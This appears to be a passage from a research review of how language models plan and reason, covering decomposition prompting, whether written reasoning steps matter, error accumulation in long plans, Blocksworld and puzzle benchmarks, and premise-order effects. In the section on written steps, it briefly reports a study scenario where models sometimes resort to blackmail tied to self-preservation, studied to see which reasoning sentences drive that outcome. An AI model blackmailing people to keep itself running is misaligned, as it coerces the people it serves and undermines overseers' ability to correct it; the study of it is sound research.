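Models still perform unevenly on related tasks. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested models on finding items in a list, and larger models became very accurate at counting from the start but remained unreliable at counting from the end. In *The Path Not Taken* (2026), many models could predict what a program does or work out how a changed intermediate value would redirect it, but not both. Neither task involves making a plan, though, and the DeepSeek and QwQ models worked backward from Blocksworld goals without being told to. Training can also encourage models to reason backward.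 A 14-billion-parameter model in *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) did so on 12% to 30% of the problems in three ordinary maths collections, and on 79% in a collection made up mainly of backward problems.

### Prompts that force a decomposition

Before reasoning models, users often had to ask for subgoals. *Least-to-most prompting* (2022) uses worked examples to get the model to list simpler subproblems, then has it solve them in order, with each answer available to the next. *Plan-and-solve prompting* (2023) replaces the examples with a general instruction to make a plan and carry it out. In both methods, the model decides how to divide the problem before it starts solving it. *Tree of thoughts* (2023) instead has the model propose several possible next steps, evaluate them and search through the resulting branches, which takes many more calls to the model.

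*ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) uses receding-horizon planning, an idea from control engineering in which a system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then plans again. The model lists the intermediate questions it would need to answer, answers the first one it hasn't already dealt with, then discards the rest and writes a new list in light of the answer. After each round it also attempts the original question. The software runs this process six times, with up to ten rounds each, and takes a majority vote over all the attempts.

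The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One version wrote its list of questions once and never revised it. Another wrote only a single next question each time, without looking further ahead. One of the tests asks for the second-to-last letter of each of four words, so that "apple, river, stone, cloud" gives "lenu". With plan-and-solve wording, the average accuracy across seven models was:

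| Version | Letter test | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without replanning | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| Without look-ahead | 48.6% | 64.2% |
| Full method | 54.5% | 66.7% |

Replanning and look-ahead both helped on average, but not for every model. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 76.8% without replanning and 75.3% with the full method. A poor decomposition can give very low accuracy. On the letter test, the same model scored 12.0% with least-to-most prompting and 80.8% with the new method. More computation doesn't explain the new method's advantage. Tripling the votes in an ordinary majority vote raised Llama's score, averaged over three prompt wordings, from 32.5% to only 35.1%, compared with 79.3% for the new method.

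Models that already reason at length gained almost nothing. Without any added instruction to plan or think step by step, Qwen3 in thinking mode rose from 79.1% to 80.2% across all the tests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss fell from 78.9% to 77.9%. These models probably already do much of this decomposition.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model may write a tidy list of subgoals without using them. It may have computed the plan inside the network, or it may use the text in a way that has little to do with what the words mean in English.

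Kambhampati's group tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) by training small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, a record of how a classical search algorithm explored it, and the correct route. For a second set of models, the group paired each maze with the record from an unrelated maze.

The swapped records worked at least as well as the correct ones. On one type of maze, models trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of the problems, those trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. On another type, models trained with correct records solved 56.2% and those trained with swapped records solved 89.1%. The models trained with swapped records never wrote a valid record of the maze they were given. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the records helped because their form was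 consistent, regardless of their meaning. In a 2025 position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue against calling such text "thinking".

A follow-up with Kambhampati as a co-author produced a different result. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial school maths problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. For problems that need 15 operations, the accuracy was:

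| Solutions in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% |
| Correct, with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% |
| None, answer only | 24.7% |
| Swapped between problems | 19.9% |

Here, swapped solutions were slightly worse than none, so the content mattered. This may be because a maze route is a series of steps, while the answer to a maths problem is a single number, which leaves no room for intermediate results. But that doesn't explain why the maze models trained on routes alone did so badly.

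The scrambled solutions show that text can be useful without being readable. They still contained the names and numbers, and their later sentences were intact. This result fits the view in *State over Tokens* (2025) that reasoning text stores the state of a computation between steps, and that its English meaning is a poor guide to what it stores. Even models trained only on correct solutions sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution.

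Puduppully and colleagues also examined whether the models choose their subgoals to suit the question. Earlier researchers had noticed that such models calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain, so a model could simply work towards the end of the chain whatever the question. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in larger problems from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra calculations led towards the end of the chain. The models do tend to work towards the end, but this can't explain most of their selectivity, since over 90% of the correct solutions still contained no unnecessary calculations.

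Flawed examples do less lasting damage if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a small model on maths solutions with planted errors, and its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%, as high as with correct examples. The examples may mainly have taught the model how to lay out a solution, which would also fit the maze results.

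Other experiments change the written reasoning of a trained model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the two, but when Jia and Mu used altered numbers in both, the rate still rose to 64.5% on difficult arithmetic. The model seems to need its written reasoning only on hard problems.

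Tests of this kind can mislead if the text states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that corrupting the last third of a finished maths solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When he first removed the sentence stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The small model had mostly been copying the stated answer. A 32-billion-parameter model copied a wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Jia and Mu's arithmetic comparison largely avoids this problem because they cut the solution off after the altered step.

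Researchers can also let the model replace its own sentences instead of planting errors. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning before a given sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They compared the final answers reached with the original sentence to those reached when the model wrote something different in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

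In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed, in its thirteenth sentence, converting the number to decimal first. From there it usually reached the correct answer, 19. The calculations that followed were necessary, but the model was likely to produce them once it had chosen this approach. The main results come from only ten maths problems and one 14-billion-parameter model, although the researchers also tried their methods on other reasoning models. A "plan" here means an approach to a problem, not a sequence of actions that a validator could check.

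Deleting a sentence once may also be too weak a test, because the model often makes the same point again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, removing sentences that formed a plan in this way had a comparatively large effect on the outcome, while removing statements about self-preservation had almost none. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning changed the models' decisions much less than sentences the models had produced in that context, so experiments with planted errors may underestimate how much the written steps matter.

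## Keeping a long plan correct

A plan can pursue the right subgoals in the right order and still fail because of one wrong detail. Each action changes which facts hold, so the model has to keep its record of the current state up to date, which researchers call *state tracking*. In the three-block problem, the hand takes C off A and must put it down before picking up another block. If the model loses track of what the hand is holding, it may continue with "pick up B", which makes the plan invalid even if every later action is correct.

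Some errors don't show until late in a plan. For example, a model that has confused two similar towers can write dozens of legal actions before it tries to lift a block that still has another one on top.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of how the other steps went, and never repairs an error. It then gets a whole plan of $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$ and 30 steps, that is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

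Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the plan length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, a plan can be about 7 steps long at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement in accuracy that hardly shows on short problems can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

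The formula is only a rough guide because both of its assumptions usually fail. Reasoning models do repair errors. If a model that gets 90% of steps right fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes before it answers, its error rate per step drops to 1%, and it gets 74% of 30-step plans right.

Errors also cluster. A model that handled 90% of problems perfectly and got every step wrong on the rest would have the same average accuracy per step as before, 90%, but it would solve 90% of the 30-step problems instead of 4%.

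Sinha and colleagues found one reason mistakes cluster, using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. Models made more mistakes on later turns when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

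In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer without written reasoning could add six at most. Addition is easier to get right than a plan, though, because the numbers can be added in any order.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula, after finding that independent errors fit their data badly. They assume that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over the length of a task and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. In the simplest case, with two ways to go wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer at length $c$ and noise rate $r$ is

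$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Here is how this compares with $p^n$ if both give 63% at length 100:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

The second curve stays near 100% and then drops steeply, although nothing about the model changes at that point. Raju and Netrapalli compared the general formula with about 200,000 answers from three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal. The formula fitted most of the results well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

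### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A steep drop of this kind started a public argument in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

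On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point their reasoning also became shorter, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

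The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. It makes three main objections:

- **Output limits.** Long solutions need a lot of text, and some models said that they were stopping early to keep the answer short.
- **Unsolvable problems.** In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot cross at all, but the Apple study had counted these cases as failures.
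- **The answer format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct, and Apple's revised paper drops those cases. But the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

Output limits explain much less. Lawsen's first version overestimated how much text the models needed. By the corrected calculation, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most models had collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the models typically made their first error around move 40 of 255, long before they reached the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) replicated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time,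 and the model still struggled at around eight disks.

The program test shows that the models knew the method. That result and the failures when the algorithm was in the prompt suggest that the difficulty was in carrying the method out, as Sinha and colleagues also argue. Accumulating errors fit the results better than a constant error rate. At a constant rate, a model that typically made its first mistake around move 40 should also fail more than half of the 31-move puzzles with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those.

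Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed even when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause. Accumulating errors could still be the main cause, because the inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network, before it chooses a token.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make the Apple argument again in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and also found sudden drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that real reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But a sharp drop is weak evidence about how a model reasons, because in the Tower of Hanoi even a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move gives 77% success with eight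 disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

If the trouble is execution, it should help to catch errors at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call to a model covered a single move, and the method repeated the call until one answer led by a fixed number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree, the wrong answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability about $(1/99)^k$. With a required lead of four votes, the whole sequence would succeed about 99% of the time, while without voting it would almost never succeed.

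### Long plans in Blocksworld

The length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. One pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their agent. The same model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

This matters for the most striking results on long plans. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, published in April 2026, Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that Gemini 3 Pro tracks the optimal plan length "with near-perfect precision". They built four series of Blocksworld problems, in which the goal mentions only a few target blocks:

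- *High towers*: 12 towers and one target block, with towers from 8 to almost 1,000 blocks high.
- *Harvest*: from 4 to 207 towers of five to eight blocks. Each tower contains one target, and the targets have to form a new tower.
- *Interleaved harvest*: the same, but with two targets in each tower, in an order that forces the planner to alternate between towers.
- *Grand challenge*: the number of towers, their height and the number of targets all increase together.

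In the standard harvest and grand challenge series, the length of an optimal plan follows from a formula. If $T$ is the set of targets and $depth(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, then

$$C_{opt} = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot depth(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

Removing each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Stacking each target after the first takes another two, one to pick it up and one to place it. In the smallest grand challenge problem, one target is under seven blocks and the other is under three. Clearing the first takes 14 actions, clearing the second takes 6, and stacking one on the other takes 2, for a total of 22.

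The prompt contained the PDDL files and one solved example. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a classical planner that aims for good plans quickly without guaranteeing the shortest, for 60 seconds per problem. The appendix gives these results:

| Series | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: optimal plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
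| Interleaved harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini found valid plans for 61 of the 174 problems, and 43 of those plans were optimal. "Near-perfect" fairly describes the valid plans in two of the series, but not the model's overall performance. The totals are low partly because the researchers deliberately included problems far beyond what any of the systems could solve.

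The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both harvest series, but the counts in the appendix come to 33% and 36%. The main text's shares of optimal plans, 21% for the standard series and 10% for the interleaved one, match the appendix, so the 58% is probably a mistake.

The comparison with LAMA is also less impressive than it looks, because LAMA was limited to 60 seconds and Gemini had no such limit. LAMA keeps searching for shorter plans as long as it runs, so the limit affects both how many problems it solves and how good its plans are. Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the optimal plan, or about 25,000 tokens for its longest grand challenge success, which had 536 steps. Generating that many tokens probably took more than a minute.

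More importantly, most of these problems need little planning. When each tower contains only one target, clearing one tower never interferes with another, so the deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld planning hard don't occur. A planner can get an optimal plan by putting every covering block on the table and then building the goal tower.

Gemini's plans were worse in the interleaved series, which removes this independence. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. With eight towers, LAMA found the optimal plan of 84 steps, while Gemini's plan took 110. From 12 towers on, Gemini's plans were shorter than LAMA's, and Gemini solved eight problems larger than any LAMA solved.

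Still, keeping a plan of several hundred steps completely correct is an achievement. In the grand challenge series, Gemini went from mostly succeeding to mostly failing at around 500 steps. By the simple formula, succeeding half the time at that length requires about 99.86% accuracy per step. Many of its failures also look like slips in execution. Of the 17 failed grand challenge plans, five had exactly the optimal number of steps, as one would expect if the model had the right method but got a block wrong somewhere.

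### Two explanations for Gemini's long plans

To test whether Gemini depended on familiar ideas about blocks, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as graphs. The table became a root node, the towers became chains of nodes leading away from it, and the hand became a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. Four operations detach and attach nodes under the same rules as the four Blocksworld actions. Researchers also use this layout, called a path-star graph, to test how models learn to plan in training.

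Gemini did about as well on the graphs as on the Blocksworld version. It solved 14 of the high-tower problems, 13 of the harvest problems and 14 of the grand challenge problems, including one with 1,284 steps that it had failed in the Blocksworld version. So it didn't need the Blocksworld vocabulary, though it may still have recognised the puzzle, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when Corrêa and colleagues disguised Blocksworld with random strings.

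Bohnet and colleagues discuss two mechanisms. In the first, the model works through the problem step by step in its written reasoning, finding the blocks above each target and removing them one by one. The summaries of Gemini's reasoning list these blocks, and the amount of reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the optimal plan. This growth is fairly weak evidence, because a model that merely drafted its plan a few times would show it too. The lists are more informative, although they come from summaries and not from the full reasoning.

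In the second mechanism, the network arranges the blocks in an internal map, with neighbouring blocks close together, and uses the map to find the right tower without searching through the prompt. This would explain how Gemini finds each chain so easily in a scrambled list of facts. But this mechanism is still a conjecture, while the first has some direct support. Nobody examined Gemini's internal activations, and earlier evidence for such maps comes from graphs that models learned in training, not ones they read in a prompt.

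### When the next move is hard to find

Unlike the high towers, the 8-puzzle has short solutions and subgoals that constantly interfere with each other. Eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty space, and moving a tile into place often disturbs others. No position needs more than 31 moves to solve.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Schepanowski and Ling gave four models 50 of these puzzles each, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt contained worked examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly by making illegal moves, which suggests that they had lost track of the board.

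The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal position before the failure. Given a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%. Its successes averaged 24 minutes and 49 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest solutions. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached 18%, even without information about their mistakes.

In a final experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and a program updated the board. None of them solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of weak planning, because the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal.

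At each call, the model saw only the current board and the previous move, so it had no record of earlier positions and no earlier plan to continue. It had to work out the solution again at every move, and if it chose different routes in two calls, one could undo the other's progress. The result does reveal a weakness, because a model that reliably found a good move from any position would still have succeeded. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 can't plan, since it solved 30% of the puzzles when it wrote the whole solution at once.

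Single steps work much better in the Tower of Hanoi than in the 8-puzzle because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that gives the correct next move. *LEAD* (2026), which also tests models on isolated steps, puts the optimal strategy in the prompt. The 8-puzzle has no comparably simple rule for the best move, so the model has to look ahead.

Newer models do much better on sliding puzzles. The perfect scores that Cheng and Ling reported for Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can't be compared directly with these results, because their boards never required moving a tile away from its destination. But the scores do show that the strongest models no longer lose track of the board in solutions of up to 40 moves.

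### Training models to recover

Solutions in training data usually contain only the steps that worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of noticing a mistake and going back. The July 2026 paper *Search, Fail, Recover* tests whether adding such examples helps. It first trains small models on correct solutions, then lets them explore while a program checks each step. It turns each failed branch into a training example in which the right response is to return to the last step before the mistake. The models start exploring near the end of each solution, where little can go wrong, and the starting point gradually moves back to the beginning.

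The clearest test was a maze-like network that showed the model only the connections leading out of its current position. A move that looked fine could lead to a dead end several steps later. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct solutions alone and 76.5% after the recovery training.

A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 65% to 82% on small Sudokus of mixed difficulty and from 29.4% to 50.4% in Blocksworld. The Blocksworld gain is 21 percentage points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 13.

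Going back explains only a small part of the Blocksworld gain. The model with recovery training was the only one to solve about a quarter of the test problems, and it went back to an earlier step in just over 11% of those successes. The rest of the gain may have come from the additional correct steps that the model produced while exploring. It makes sense that going back matters little in Blocksworld, because every action can be undone, so legal moves never lead to a true dead end as they often do in the maze.

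When the researchers tripled the practice on failures for Sudoku, the models chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles. All of these tasks have exact rules, so the researchers could use a program to find where each attempt had failed.

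## The order of facts in the prompt

To keep a plan correct, a model has to find the right facts in the prompt at each step. Language models have often reasoned much better when the facts came in a convenient order, although the order should make no difference. A state is just a set of facts, so "B is on the table, C is on A" describes the same situation as "C is on A, B is on the table". Nearly all the evidence that order matters comes from *deduction*, where a model derives a conclusion from given facts and rules, and very little comes from planning itself.

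### Why order can matter

Suppose A is true and these rules hold:

1. If A, then B.
2. If B, then C.
3. If C, then D.
4. If D, then E.

The task is to prove E. Someone who reads the rules in this order can draw a new conclusion from each one and has the proof by the end of the list. If the list starts with rule 4, the reader doesn't yet know whether D is true and has to come back to that rule later.

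Language models have a similar difficulty, because they process each rule using only the text before it. In the order above, the model could already work out that C is true while processing rule 2. In the reverse order, it processes "If D, then E" before it has any information about D. It can still attend to the whole list when it writes its answer, but it then has to search the list for each rule it needs.

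Training text may add to the effect. People who write proofs or instructions usually state things in the order they use them, so models get less practice at using facts stated out of order. Chen, Chi and colleagues suggested both explanations in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) but did not test either.

### Measuring disorder

Chen and colleagues describe the order of a list with *Kendall's tau*, which compares it with the order of the proof, pair by pair. For $n$ rules,

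$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in proof order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for the proof order, −1 for its exact reverse and usually near 0 for a random shuffle. The four rules above form six pairs. In the order 2, 1, 4, 3, two pairs are reversed (2 comes before 1, and 4 before 3) and the other four are not, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

The last column of this table shows how many times a reader must go through the list from top to bottom to prove E, if they apply each rule as soon as its condition holds.

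| Order of the rules | Pairs in proof order | Tau | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Tau is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. The second order has a higher tau than the third but needs one more pass. A reader who works backward from the goal needs only one pass through the reverse order, even though it looks like the worst. E requires D, the next rule derives D from C, and so on.

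### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues generated logic problems with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each proof needed 4 to 12 rules, some with two or three conditions, and each problem also included 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules as distractors. They used 200 problems for each proof length and varied tau over five values, which made 27,000 problems across the three numbers of distractors. The conclusion was always provable, and the model had to write out the proof. An answer counted as correct only if every step was valid.

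These are the success rates for proofs with 12 rules and no distractors:

| Tau | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (reverse) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in proof order. The effect depended on the length of the proof. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo solved about 99% of the problems in any order. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, got steadily worse as the order moved away from proof order. GPT-4-turbo did better with the exact reverse order than with some of the mixed orders, and this also held with 10 and 11 rules. Chen and colleagues point out that the reverse order suits reasoning backward from the conclusion.

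Distractors made the order matter more. When the rules were in one of the three mixed orders, GPT-4-turbo solved 16% fewer of the 12-rule problems than in proof order without distractors, and 30% fewer with ten distractors. For PaLM 2-L, the drop grew from 24% to 50%.

Models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text, so the position of the relevant rules could have caused some of these differences. Chen and colleagues checked this by placing all the relevant rules at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the list. On eight-rule problems with ten distractors, PaLM 2-L solved 67% to 68% when the relevant rules were in proof order and 39% to 40% when they were in reverse order, regardless of where in the list they were placed.

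The most common error was to invent a missing fact. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. If the next rule was "If D, then E" and they had not yet derived D, they often stated that D was true and concluded E. Listing the rules in reverse order instead of proof order raised the share of 12-rule problems with this error from 1.5% to 12.5% for GPT-4-turbo and from 8.5% to 30.0% for PaLM 2-L. The equivalent mistake in a plan would be to include an action whose preconditions don't hold.

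Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems, a collection they call R-GSM. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of his remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes everything into 5-dollar bills. The last sentence before the question adds that he lost 10 bills on the way home. He lost them before spending any, so he had 40 bills left, 20 after spending half and 60 after tripling his money, which he changed into 240 five-dollar bills. All four models got this wrong. The wrong answer printed in the paper subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and gets 290.

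R-GSM probably overstates the effect of reordering, because the researchers looked for orders that made a model fail and kept those that left the correct answer unchanged. A story told out of order is also harder for people to follow. The logic problems are better evidence, because their orders did not depend on the models' mistakes and their rules have no chronological order.

### When other orders work better

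Putting the facts in proof order is not always best. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to provoke a typical human mistake. They illustrate it with a card puzzle. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Many people conclude that Mary has an ace, but Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is the true one.

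According to the theory behind the test, people treat the first premise as a question about which alternative is true, and the second as its answer. If the premise about Sally's king comes first, there is not yet a question for it to answer. Reversing the premises corrected 68% of these mistakes for GPT-4.5, 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures cover only problems where the model made the predicted mistake in the original order, so some answers might have improved on a second attempt even without the reversal.

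*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on generalisations that allow exceptions, as in "Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies", and found no consistent effect of premise order. Without solved examples in the prompt, models usually did better on this form of argument when the specific fact about Tweety came first, but with examples they often did better when the generalisation came first. In another form of argument, putting the specific fact first helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-4 Turbo. With only two premises, there is hardly anything to search for, so these differences may reflect sensitivity to phrasing more than difficulty with reading back and forth.

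The findings above don't cover newer reasoning models on long lists. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on a puzzle called 2-SAT. Each constraint gives two statements, at least one of which must be true ("Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team"). The model has to satisfy all the constraints together or recognise that this is impossible.

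The researchers compared the order in which their program built each problem with a random order. The order made a statistically significant difference in all four types of problem they compared. In one type, shuffling helped. The original order grouped related constraints together, and the researchers think these groups led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early.

Another experiment varied where in the list a single constraint appeared. This constraint linked two otherwise separate parts of the problem, but its position had no significant effect. This may be because many models, in their written reasoning, restated the problem as an unordered set of constraints before trying to solve it.

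### How models represent different orders

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) studied 16 small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that those that reasoned well whatever the order of the facts represented differently ordered versions of a problem differently.

The problems were lists of equations such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4. To find G(F(3)), the model has to follow the chain from 3 to 7 to −2 and ignore the other two equations. Tao generated 100 problems in each of three settings and presented each problem in the same 50 orders, which made 5,000 prompts per setting.

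For each prompt, Tao averaged the network's internal activations over the whole text, separately for each layer. This gives a list of numbers $h_{t,p}$ for problem $t$ in order $p$. The average over all $T$ problems in the same order is $\mu_p$, and the average over all $P$ orders is $\mu$. The measure of how clearly a layer distinguishes the orders is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \lVert \mu_p - \mu \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_{p,t} \lVert h_{t,p} - \mu_p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

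where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The top is large if the orders have very different averages, and the bottom is large if problems in the same order vary a lot. Tao then averaged the result over the layers.

More accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly. The rank correlation between accuracy and how clearly a model distinguished them was 0.86 for two-step chains with four distracting chains, 0.73 for two-step chains with seven, and 0.62 for three-step chains. After Tao adjusted for model size, the three-step correlation was no longer statistically significant.

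To follow a chain through a shuffled list, a model has to keep track of where each equation is, so information about the order could be useful even though the answer doesn't depend on it. But the measure may pick up superficial differences in position, as Tao acknowledges. The accuracy scores are also averages over all 50 orders, so they show which models solve shuffled problems well overall, but not which models lose the least accuracy when the order changes.

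### Longer reasoning and other remedies

A model that writes out its reasoning can copy the facts it needs into a better order, so longer reasoning should reduce the effect. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence for this. Their prompts describe a line of people with statements such as "James is in front of Andrew", in random order, and ask whether one person is in front of another. Each problem also has a second version, with the statements in a new order and some of them turned round ("Andrew is behind James"). For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 achieved:

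| Reasoning effort | Correct, first version | Correct, second version | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Much of the inconsistency without reasoning may have come from the wording. When Jiang and Zhai only reshuffled the statements, the accuracy of the GPT models changed by at most 1.4 points. When they also turned every statement around, accuracy fell by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

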